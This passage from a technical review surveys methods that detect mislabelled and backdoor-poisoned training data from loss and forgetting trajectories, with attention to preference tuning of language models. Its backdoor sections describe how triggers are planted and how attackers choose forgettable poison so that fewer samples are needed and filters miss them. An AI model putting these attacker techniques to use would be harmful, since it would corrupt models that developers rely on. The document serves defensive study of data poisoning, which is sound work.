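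A flag was therefore good evidence of a problem, but most problems went unflagged. If the SNLI rates hold for the whole dataset, about 11,000 flagged examples and 19,000 unflagged ones were doubtful. For WinoGrande, the estimates are about 20 and 5,000. All these estimates are rough because the samples were small. The check also counted ambiguous examples together with mislabelled ones. Several people had labelled part of SNLI, and they often disagreed on the examples with low confidence.

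Zero is a poor cut-off for AUM, because in CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM when 40% of the labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues therefore set the cut-off by moving a small share of the images into an invented extra class. The model can fit these images only by memorising them, so their AUMs show how low the AUM of a wrong label tends to be. They counted any other image as mislabelled if its AUM was at or below the 99th percentile of this group. A preference pair has no spare third label, so the nearest equivalent would be to swap the labels on some trusted pairs.

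With many random label errors, precision and recall were mostly 90% or higher. The hardest case was a dataset with many classes and few label errors. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, the method removed 13% of the images and reduced the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photos, it removed under 3% and the test error barely changed.

Systematic errors were harder to find. Pleiss and colleagues gave some images in each class the label of the next class, as if people often mistook birds for dogs but never for anything else. When this affected 40% of CIFAR-10, cleaning the data reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, although a model trained on just the correctly labeled images reached 10.8%. With 40% random errors, cleaning reduced the test error to 12.5%. If 40% of all birds are labeled "dog", the model learns to give every bird a probability of roughly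 60% for "bird" and 40% for "dog", so the margins of right and wrong labels change similarly during training. The method still worked well with 20% systematic errors. An attacker's label flips are also systematic, and even if they are a small share of the dataset, they may be a large share of the pairs on one topic.

### Comparing an example with a reference

*Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps each example's whole loss trajectory instead of reducing it to one or two numbers. Its method, MAP-D, needs reference groups of 250 training examples each, such as typical images, atypical images, images with random labels and images with added visual noise. The model trains on these along with the rest of the data. For any other example, MAP-D finds the 20 reference examples whose loss trajectories are closest to its own in Euclidean distance. It uses the share of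 each kind among the 20 as the probability that the example belongs to that kind. BaDLoss, a later detector for backdoored data, builds on this method.

MAP-D classified 82% of held-out ImageNet examples correctly when Siddiqui and colleagues used only the four kinds of example with the most distinct trajectories. Accuracy fell to 78% when they added randomly labelled images and images from outside the dataset's usual range, because the trajectories of these two kinds overlap. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how well MAP-D finds wrong labels. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish kinds whose trajectories coincide. It also can't identify a kind that is missing from the reference groups.

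Another approach is to keep training the model on new data and see which old examples it forgets. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, divided each dataset in half. They trained a model on the first half until it fitted every label, then continued training on the second half alone. An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch after which the model always gets it wrong.

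A bird mislabelled as a dog has many similar, correctly labelled examples in the second half of the data, and training on these quickly changes the prediction back to "bird". A rare example has almost no similar examples there, so the model forgets it only slowly, through small random changes. A complex example has similar examples whose labels agree with its own, so the model tends not to forget it. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with more parameters than examples. In that model, rare examples are also forgotten if the second phase continues indefinitely, so distinguishing them from mislabelled ones depends on when training stops.

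Their experiments mostly followed this pattern. In one, they built 20 classes from CIFAR-100, each with subgroups of between 32 and 500 images. Subgroup size strongly affected when the model learned an image but hardly affected when it forgot one. In another, they mixed photos with handwritten digits, which are much simpler. The model learned many correctly labelled photos as slowly as mislabelled ones, but in the second phase it forgot mainly the mislabelled ones.

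Maini and colleagues also compared several scores on data with 10% random label errors. The table gives each score's AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Chance is 0.5. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
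| Epoch after which the model is always right | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Confidence summed over training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Forgetting events were hardly better than chance at finding mislabelled images on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the mislabelled images had fewer forgetting events than the correctly labelled ones. Maini and colleagues suspect that the model often learns a wrong label so late that it has little time left to forget it, as with pair B. Toneva and colleagues may have got a better result partly because of their rule for examples that the model never learned. Confidence, which needs no second training phase, did as well as second-split forgetting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but much worse on Imagenette.

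The method also worked on text, at least for the clearest cases. Maini and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. The ten sentences they list as forgotten earliest were all mislabeled, including "Lacks depth", which the dataset marked as positive.

Second-split forgetting can still flag correct examples as errors. When Maini and colleagues trained a model to tell horses from planes, it quickly forgot planes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones. The labels were right, but the model had been relying on the background. A model could similarly forget a correctly labeled preference pair in which the shorter answer is better, if the longer answer wins in most other pairs. The result also depends on the learning rate in the second phase. The model forgets almost nothing if the rate is too low and nearly everything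 if it is too high.

### Why removing outliers harms rare groups

Many datasets have a long tail of many rare kinds of example, each with only a few members. No broad rule covers these examples, so a model can label new ones of the same kind correctly only if it has memorised the labels of those it saw in training. Here an example counts as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it but tends to get it wrong when trained without it.

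*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated how much each training example affects the model's predictions. It found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. Anything that limits memorisation therefore reduces accuracy most on under-represented groups.

For example, a preference dataset might have 5,000 pairs about everyday cooking and three about a rare metabolic disease. If a filter deletes three of the cooking pairs, the model can still learn the same thing from the thousands that remain. If it deletes the three medical pairs, the dataset no longer covers the disease. The model probably learned the medical pairs late, so a filter for unusual trajectories is more likely to delete them. Losing them would hardly change average accuracy, so the developer might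 never notice.

Deletion experiments support the argument. Toneva and colleagues could remove the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy. When they removed 5,000 images at a time, accuracy generally fell further if the model had forgotten those images more often. The trend reversed only for some of the most forgotten images, which probably included errors. Maini and colleagues found that removing the images a model learned last did more damage than removing images at random. Removing the images it forgot first in the second phase did less damage than random removal, even when the researchers had added no label errors.

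Difficult examples can be more useful than easy ones. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only the most variable third of WinoGrande, it scored 87.6% on a separate test of the same skill. It scored 86.0% after training on all the data and 83.9% after training on the third with the highest confidence. On WinoGrande's own validation questions, the model trained on the most variable third scored one point lower than the model trained on everything. Training on only the most variable 17% failed altogether, so some easy examples were still necessary.

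### Which labels a model learns first

Many detectors rely on models learning correct labels before memorising wrong ones. This order holds on average in the usual kind of training, where each update uses a small batch of examples. In the ImageNet experiments of Siddiqui and colleagues, the model learned typical images fastest and randomly labelled ones slowest. Pleiss and colleagues rely on the same order when they stop training before the model has memorised the wrong labels.

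However, when Maini and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, it learned many correctly labelled and mislabelled images at the same time. Learning time also depended on the optimiser. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and is widely used for language models, their model learned easy and hard images at about the same time. Second-split forgetting was less sensitive to the choice of optimiser.

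Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113, with some answers replaced by random wrong ones and the full training set used for each update. With Adam and two other optimisers, the networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat earlier than the correct ones, and the gap was larger when wrong answers were rarer.

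Liu and Lu explain this through the gradients. Let $g_c$ and $g_n$ be the summed gradients of the $N_c$ correct and $N_n$ wrong examples. After a small step along the full gradient, the average loss of each group falls in proportion to

$$s_c = \frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_c}, \qquad s_n = \frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_n}.$$

At the start of training, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive. Because $N_n$ is small, each wrong example can have a larger effect on the update than each correct one. When every update uses the full training set, the same wrong examples act together each time. Small batches contain different wrong examples, and a step that helps the network fit those in one batch seldom helps with those in the next. Liu and Lu therefore expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches. The task probably contributes too, because these networks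 learn the arithmetic rule late, and until then correct answers are as arbitrary to them as wrong ones.

Liu and Lu also describe the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but their figures don't show that the network was fitting wrong labels. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network's predictions matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first epoch, and 6.5% and 46.3% after the second. A network that had learned nothing from the wrong labels would match about as many of them. After the first epoch, the network misread 97.1% of the correctly labelled digits. If it misread the wrongly labelled digits equally often, and each wrong label was chosen at random from the nine other digits, it would match 97.1/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch, and the calculated and reported rates agree even more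 closely when 20% of the labels are wrong.

The evidence that models learn wrong labels first comes from arithmetic with full-batch training, which is unlike ordinary preference tuning. The image experiments also differ from it, because they repeat the data many times. Toneva and colleagues needed about 25 epochs before their ranking of examples by forgetting events came reasonably close to the final one. A single-epoch preference run gives the model much less opportunity to memorise a wrong label late in training.

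## Experiments with backdoored classifiers: is poison learned faster or slower?

Classifiers learn some backdoors much faster than clean data and others more slowly, and the same attack can switch from slow to fast when the attacker adds more poisoned examples. Most of the evidence comes from work on image classifiers published between 2021 and 2025. In a typical experiment, the researchers add a trigger to a few percent of the training images and relabel those images as one target class. They aim to produce a classifier that still labels ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to the target class.

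Three attacks come up repeatedly. BadNets adds a small patch to the image. The blended attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Clean-label attacks add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

### Backdoors that the model learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, planted nine backdoors in CIFAR-10, one at a time, poisoning 10% of the images each time. For all nine attacks, average training loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The other three attacks were a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes and two attacks that work on the network's internal features.

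Networks probably learn poisoned images faster because a trigger is a simpler cue than anything in a clean image. Cats vary a lot, so a network needs time to learn what they have in common, whereas the trigger is usually much the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would need more poisoned images to work. In their experiments, the loss on poisoned images fell faster for stronger attacks and, for BadNets, when the share of poisoned images was raised from 1% to 10%.

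Low loss was still a poor way to find the poisoned images, because after 20 epochs the network had learned many clean images too. In a run with 10% BadNets poison, the researchers took the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these were poisoned, while a random choice would give 10%. The figure was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

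Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore changes the training so that the gap between poisoned and clean images stays open:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, ABL replaces each example's loss $\ell$ with $\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$, where $\gamma=0.5$. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above 0.5 and raises it again once it is below. Clean images tend to stay near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the labelled class. The loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that it ends up below the threshold anyway.
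2. ABL sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. The network trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to regain accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, training lowers the loss on most of the data but raises it on the examples set aside. This breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

With the threshold in place, every image that ABL set aside in the BadNets runs on all three datasets was poisoned. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on clean data without any defence.

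ABL very reliably finds a small number of the poisoned images, but it misses most. When the researchers deleted the 1% of images it had set aside and retrained the network from scratch, BadNets still succeeded every time, because about 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images remained. They had to delete 20% of the data before retraining brought the success rate down to 11%, and at least half of those 10,000 images were clean.

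The unlearning in step 4 needs so few examples because the poisoned images share a target class and usually a trigger. This may not carry over to preference pairs with varied triggers, such as the angry sentences Dutta and colleagues used. The loss threshold would also need adjusting, because a network with ten classes starts with a loss of about 2.3, while a preference pair in DPO starts at 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would take effect as soon as the pair's margin reached 0.43, which leaves little room for poisoned and honest pairs to separate.

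### Attacks that the model learns slowly

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the blended attack and the clean-label stripes. In most cases the loss again fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, especially with more poison or a stronger trigger. In some BadNets runs it fell more slowly on poisoned images, even though the attack had a high success rate on the trained network.

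Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation was responsible. Many training runs randomly crop or alter the images, which may destroy a small patch. Li and colleagues had turned augmentation off for their attacks, which might explain why BadNets was among the fastest in their experiment. If so, a developer's routine choice about augmentation can determine whether poison looks unusually easy or hard to learn.

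The poisoning rate can matter just as much. Wu and colleagues ran ABL on CIFAR-10 against a clean-label attack and had it set aside 500 images. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. One possible reason is that each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. At a 10% rate, every image in the target class would carry the trigger, so the trigger alone would identify the class. At 5%, half of the class would lack the trigger, so the network would also have to learn what the class looks like.

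Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, also found that a network can learn poison either faster or more slowly than clean images. They tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned between 0.05% and 3% of the images. Images blended with random noise were much harder to learn than clean ones at a low poisoning rate but easier at a high rate. Presumably, at some rate in between, the average poisoned image is about as hard to learn as the average clean one.

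Forgetting follows the same pattern. For the blended attack, Wu and colleagues measured the share of images with a forgetting event in each epoch. Among poisoned images, this share fell as they added more poison or strengthened the trigger. It was lower than among clean images only when both the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were high enough. Rare or faint poison is thus forgotten often, as hard legitimate data is.

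Gradients gave a more consistent signal. At every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested, the poisoned images had larger gradients than the clean ones, and their gradients were more similar to one another. The difference was greatest early in training. But the similarity is measured across the whole group of poisoned images, so a defender would already need to know which images are poisoned. Gradient size can be measured for each example, but honest examples that contradict the model's current predictions also have large gradients.

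### The poison that a model forgets

Poisoned examples within a single attack also differ in how often the network forgets them. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with about one blended image for every 20 clean ones and counted forgetting events for the poisoned images. The network never forgot 66.1% of them, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice. In a follow-up, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a slightly smaller network, which forgot about 38% of the poisoned images at least once.

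A defender who deletes never-forgotten examples as suspicious may weaken the attack only somewhat. Xia and colleagues removed poisoned images in order, starting with those that had the fewest forgetting events. Removing the first 40% hardly changed the attack success rate. Between 40% and 60% the attack weakened somewhat, although the network had never forgotten any of the images removed up to that point. Beyond 60%, when forgettable images were removed too, the success rate fell rapidly. Removing images at random weakened the attack from the start.

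A filter that deletes never-forgotten examples would therefore remove about two thirds of the poison but leave the third that contributes most to the backdoor. If the network also never forgot 31% of the clean images, as in the experiment of Toneva and colleagues, the filter would delete about 15,500 of them along with 1,650 poisoned ones. At most about one deletion in ten would then be correct, though this is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different networks.

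Attackers can use the same result to choose which images to poison. Xia and colleagues trained a network on a set of poisoned images, replaced the half with the fewest forgetting events with new random ones, and repeated the process ten times. On CIFAR-10, the final set needed 25% to 53% fewer images than a randomly selected set to reach the same attack success rate. When the victim's network or training settings differed from the attacker's, the reduction was 14% to 59%.

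This selection was designed to reduce the number of poisoned images needed, which makes an attack less conspicuous in general, rather than to evade a particular filter. But it favours images that the network keeps forgetting, so an attacker who only wants to save effort could end up with poison that a search for easily learned examples would miss. The defender also couldn't predict from the clean data which images these are. According to Li, Xia and colleagues, a poisoned image's effectiveness depends on the interaction between the image and the trigger, not on the image alone.

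It is less clear whether forgettable poison is the most potent kind outside image data. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing which code samples to poison, including selection by forgetting events, using five kinds of trigger, such as inert statements and renamed variables. When the task was to judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing, each previously published selection method failed badly on at least one kind of trigger. Their own method, which compares the model's output on a sample before and after neutralising the trigger, worked on all five.

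Lee and colleagues' results also show that a raw attack success rate can mislead when there are only two possible answers. In a test on detecting vulnerable code, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, they reached a success rate of 70.7% with one trigger. An unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer about 57% of the time, so the poison added only 14 points. The same caution applies to preference pairs, which have only two possible rankings.

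### Comparing each image with trusted ones

If poison can be either too easy or too hard to learn, a detector could look for loss trajectories that are unusual in any direction. Alex and colleagues built such a detector, BaDLoss, from MAP-D, which classifies examples by comparing their loss trajectories with those of reference groups. BaDLoss needs only one reference group, a set of 250 images the defender knows are clean.

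The defender trains a network for 30 epochs on all the data, including the trusted images, and records the loss of every image after each epoch. Epochs in which the average loss suddenly spikes don't count. Let $s_i$ be the list of losses for image $i$, and let $N_i$ be the 50 trusted trajectories closest to it. The image's score is its average distance from these 50:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\in N_i}\lVert s_i-g\rVert_2.$$

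BaDLoss rejects the 40% of images with the highest scores, and the defender trains a new network on the rest. Alex and colleagues tested this with several attacks in the same dataset and with one attack at a time. The table gives the average attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset and attacks | Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven at once | None | 81.1% | 91.8% |
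| CIFAR-10, seven at once | BaDLoss | 8.0% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one at a time | None | 79.2% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one at a time | BaDLoss | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| GTSRB, six at once | None | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| GTSRB, six at once | BaDLoss | 10.3% | 94.8% |
| GTSRB, one at a time | None | 74.4% | 97.6% |
| GTSRB, one at a time | BaDLoss | 32.7% | 94.7% |

BaDLoss did much better than a filter that assumes poison is easy to learn. Alex and colleagues adapted ABL so that it deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained the network. They left out ABL's unlearning step because they found it unstable, so this did not test the full method. With one attack at a time on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 81.3%, slightly higher than with no defence. BaDLoss had trouble with the clean-label stripes. In the combined CIFAR-10 test, their success rate fell only from 45% to 34%. On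 GTSRB, where the stripes were the only attack, it rose from 57% to 61%.

BaDLoss's drawback is that it removes a lot of clean data. In the combined test, about 8% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned (4,000 of 50,000 images), and BaDLoss rejected about 20,000 images. Even if these included every poisoned image, about 16,000 were clean, which is four fifths of the rejected images and more than a third of all the clean images. Against a single attack that poisons 1% of the data, at least 97.5% of the rejected images are clean.

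The network lost only about three points of accuracy in the combined test, probably because each CIFAR-10 class has thousands of similar images. A network trained on a dataset with a long tail would lose more. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may be more likely to reject images from minority classes, because classes with little training data can have unstable trajectories. Deleting these images could make the network even worse on classes where it is already weak.

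Using 50 neighbours probably adds to this problem. If one kind of example makes up 2% of the data, a random set of 250 trusted images would contain about five of that kind, so at least 45 of the 50 neighbours would be of other kinds. An example of that kind could then get a high score even if its trajectory exactly matched those of the five. In preference data, the same could happen to the three pairs about a rare metabolic disease in the earlier example, since a random trusted set would probably contain none like them.

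Alex and colleagues also acknowledge that BaDLoss will struggle when the trajectories of poisoned and clean images match. An attacker could aim for this, as the later section on adaptive attacks describes. It could also happen by accident, because the same trigger can be harder to learn than clean data at one poisoning rate and easier at another.

### Text classifiers

Text triggers range from an obvious inserted sentence to a subtle choice of words, and the training record reveals the obvious ones much better. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds, mainly on BERT-based classifiers trained for three epochs. It usually poisoned 20% of the data, far more than most of the preference attacks described earlier.

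SEEP starts from the examples that are easiest for the model. It averages $1/(1-p_e)$ over the epochs, where $p_e$ is again the probability of the recorded label, and takes the 1% of examples with the highest values as seeds. This formula exaggerates differences between near-certain predictions, turning a probability of 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. SEEP then adds the five nearest neighbours of each seed, measured in the model's last hidden layer, and repeats this step until the new examples no longer resemble the seeds.

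One attack inserted the sentence "I watched this movie" into film reviews. SEEP found all the poisoned reviews and wrongly flagged 0.03% of the honest ones. Another attack, LWS, replaced words with synonyms. SEEP missed 9.5% of these reviews and flagged 5.7% of the honest ones. Retraining without the flagged reviews reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 29.4%. A model trained only on clean data gave the attacker's label 22.4% of the time, so most of the remaining success was probably ordinary error.

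He et al. also tried deleting the same number of examples using the training record alone, without the neighbour search. The table shows the attack success rate after retraining. QNLI is a dataset about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the sentence inserted into it was "no cross, no crown".

| Attack | Dataset | Training record alone | SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | Film reviews | 4.1% | 2.3% |
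| Inserted sentence | QNLI | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Synonyms | Film reviews | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| Synonyms | QNLI | 48.8% | 15.6% |

The researchers suggest that the model needs more training steps to connect the synonyms with the attacker's label. If so, poisoned reviews with synonyms would not stand out as easy to learn, at least within three epochs. The neighbour search could still find them because they were close together in the hidden layer.

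This makes the choice of seeds critical. When He and colleagues used the plain average of $p_e$ instead, a few honest examples got into the seeds, and the neighbour search then added many more. In the synonym attack, the share of honest examples flagged rose from 5.7% to 46.3% for film reviews and from 0.5% to 87.9% for QNLI.

SEEP also reduced the synonym attack's success rate when only 1% of the data was poisoned, from 83.9% to 26.3% for film reviews and from 95.1% to 29.6% for QNLI. These success rates don't measure how much honest data SEEP removed. With 1% poisoned, there are about as many seeds as poisoned examples, so some seeds must be honest unless they include nearly all the poison. In AG News, a set of news articles, SEEP flagged an average of 13.4% of the honest articles when 20% of the data was poisoned, and about two thirds of its flags were correct. If the same error rates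 applied with 1% poisoned, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

### Pairs of images and captions

Evidence from models without fixed classes is more limited. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Its loss compares each matching pair with the mismatched pairs in the same batch. They put a trigger on 1,500 of 3 million images, gave those images captions about bananas, and then adapted ABL to find the poisoned pairs.

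The adapted detector scores every pair with a clean CLIP model, not by training dynamics, and flags the pairs whose image and caption match worst. It found about 970 of the 1,500 BadNets pairs and 814 of the 1,500 blended ones. In a clean-label attack, where the images really did have captions about bananas, it found 3 of 1,500.

Unlearning most of the BadNets pairs didn't stop the attack, which still succeeded 99.9% of the time, probably because about 530 poisoned pairs had escaped detection. In a separate run, Bansal and colleagues found that 75 poisoned pairs were enough for a 95% success rate. A filter would therefore have to find well over 95% of the 1,500 pairs to stop the attack by deletion.

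The closest equivalent for preference data would be to score each pair with a trusted reward model. This should find pairs whose chosen answer is plainly harmful, but it would probably miss poisoned pairs with defensible labels, like the "Venetian Blinds" example from Fu and colleagues.

The CLIP experiment can't settle whether a model learns poisoned image-caption pairs faster or slower than honest ones. Alex and colleagues expect BaDLoss to work far less well in self-supervised contrastive learning, where a model learns by comparing unlabeled examples with one another. They cite earlier work in which poisoned and clean examples had much more similar trajectories under this kind of training than in ordinary classification.

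### Correct labels and no trigger

Some attacks use neither wrong labels nor a trigger. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues made small changes to correctly labelled training images so that the trained network would misclassify one particular test image. The average training curves showed no sign of the attack, as expected, since it is meant to change the network's answer only on that image.

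Filtering by individual loss doesn't solve the problem. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) found that dropping the highest-loss examples removed more unpoisoned images than poisoned ones. A slightly altered image with a correct label needn't be hard to learn, whereas rare or mislabelled unpoisoned images often are. The paper's defence, EPIC, drops examples whose gradients are isolated from those of other examples. It is likely to drop some rare unpoisoned examples too, since they may have few close neighbours.

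### Trajectories as frequencies

The strongest detection results reported for loss trajectories come from Telltale, a method Gao, Peng and colleagues presented in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025). They found that the loss trajectories of poisoned and benign examples overlapped so much that separating them directly was almost impossible. Telltale discards the part of each trajectory before the model has converged, because the relative differences are larger afterwards. It then converts the rest into frequencies and uses a clustering algorithm to look for outliers. It needs no trusted examples.

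Across their tests, which included images, audio and text, Gao and colleagues report that Telltale found at least 95.5% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of the benign ones. If 1% of a dataset were poisoned, about 61% of the flags would be correct at these rates, compared with at most 2.5% for BaDLoss.

The conversion to frequencies can't create a difference that was absent before. For two trajectories $a$ and $b$ of length $T$, with Fourier transforms $A$ and $B$,

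$$\sum_{t}|a_t-b_t|^2=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{f}|A_f-B_f|^2.$$

The distance between the full transforms is therefore the same as the distance between the trajectories, apart from a constant factor. A method can only do better through its choice of which part of the trajectory and which features of the transform to use. For example, it could ignore timing and compare only the strength of each frequency. It would then treat losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 as identical to losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which differ at every epoch but contain the same frequencies at the same strength.

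Hard legitimate examples can fluctuate too, as their forgetting events show. The false positive rate can be low across a whole dataset but high among these examples. If they made up 1% of the honest data, a detector with an overall rate of 0.61% could still be flagging 61% of them.

Telltale also needs a long enough record after convergence to reveal a pattern. Image classifiers often train for dozens of epochs, which provides one. A single-epoch preference run may end before it reaches a comparable period, even if the developer saves many checkpoints.

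## Experiments with honest preference pairs: difficulty and labelling error

Some honest preference pairs are consistently harder than others for language models. Of the hardest pairs, some are mislabelled, some have disputed labels, and some are labelled correctly but are still beyond the model's ability. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 detect randomly flipped labels among these pairs much better than chance, but they also flag many honest pairs. The experiments below all use language models or reward models, so they are closer to preference poisoning than the image experiments are, but none involved an attacker.

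### Trajectories when the model sees each pair once

The log of a one-epoch preference run holds at most one loss per pair, so researchers can count forgetting events only by running saved checkpoints over the whole dataset. This misses anything that happens between checkpoints, and the counts depend on the order of the data. A pair's margin depends only on what the model has learned from other pairs until the model trains on that pair, after which it also reflects that update. Two nearly identical pairs can therefore have different trajectories just because the model trained on one early and the other late.

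Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, avoided this problem by scoring only pairs that the model had not trained on. They defined a pair's learned step as the first training step after which its DPO margin stays above 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.60 for the chosen answer. They measured it for 300 UltraFeedback test pairs in 40 runs, training four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten random subsets of the training data each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, so a pair's difficulty isn't due to chance in a single run. This doesn't show why a pair is hard, though, since a wrong label would probably also make it hard in every run.

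The learned step is expensive because the model has to score every pair after every update. With 948 steps, the highest value in these runs, a dataset of 200,000 pairs would need about 190 million evaluations. Gao and colleagues therefore used a cheaper measure, the validation loss:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a separate model on each half for one epoch.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss of the pairs in the other half.
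3. Repeat this with two new splits and average the three losses for each pair.

The six half-size runs take about as much compute as three full epochs, which is more than the one-epoch run the developer wanted. Scoring 200,000 pairs takes another 600,000 evaluations. The validation loss does reproduce the learned step well, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 for the four models.

A validation loss comes from finished models, so it omits the training trajectory and can't show whether a model forgot a pair and relearned it. It also measures how well the rest of the data predicts a pair's label, which helps detect isolated errors but not coordinated poison. A random split puts about half of an attacker's pairs in each half of the training data. If a model learns the backdoor from one half, it will probably also give a low loss to the poisoned pairs in the other. The reward models of Baumgärtner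 and colleagues similarly ranked most unseen poisoned pairs as the attacker intended.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues then ran DPO on only the pairs with the lowest validation loss, keeping the easiest 50% for UltraFeedback. The table compares this with DPO on all the pairs. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, here corrected for length. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

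| Model | Pairs used | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All | 15.1% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Easiest 50% | 27.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | All | 18.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Easiest 50% | 24.9% | 48.8% |

The AlpacaEval 2 scores for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But Gao and colleagues also ran their own comparison with four models, and including the difficult pairs lowered the overall win rate by 9.4%. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

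Filtering lowered Mistral's maths score. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of difficult maths pairs and partly to answers that no longer followed the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

To find out whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, the researchers swapped the labels of the hardest 40% in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Performance still declined, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. The test makes it unlikely that nearly all of these labels were wrong, but it can't rule out a large minority of errors, because swapping every label also corrupts the correct ones.

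Their examples suggest a mixture of labelling errors and difficult tasks. In one of the three pairs with the highest loss, the user asks the model to punctuate a short phrase. The rejected answer does so, while the chosen answer adds a long, unrequested travel description. Around the 60th percentile, where performance began to decline, all three examples had correct labels but difficult tasks, such as adding an eight-digit number to a 15-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino.

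Difficulty also depends on the model. On the Argilla data, a model with 3 billion parameters performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and one with 14 billion performed best with the easiest 81%. Some pairs that hurt the small model were probably useful to the large one, which would be unlikely if their labels were wrong.

### Keeping the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest DPO margins. They compute the margins with a Llama-3 model that has already been preference-tuned, so they need no extra training runs.

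The table gives their results. The reward-model columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. The DPO columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model, hardest 10% | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs | DPO, hardest 10% | DPO, random 10% | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
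| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

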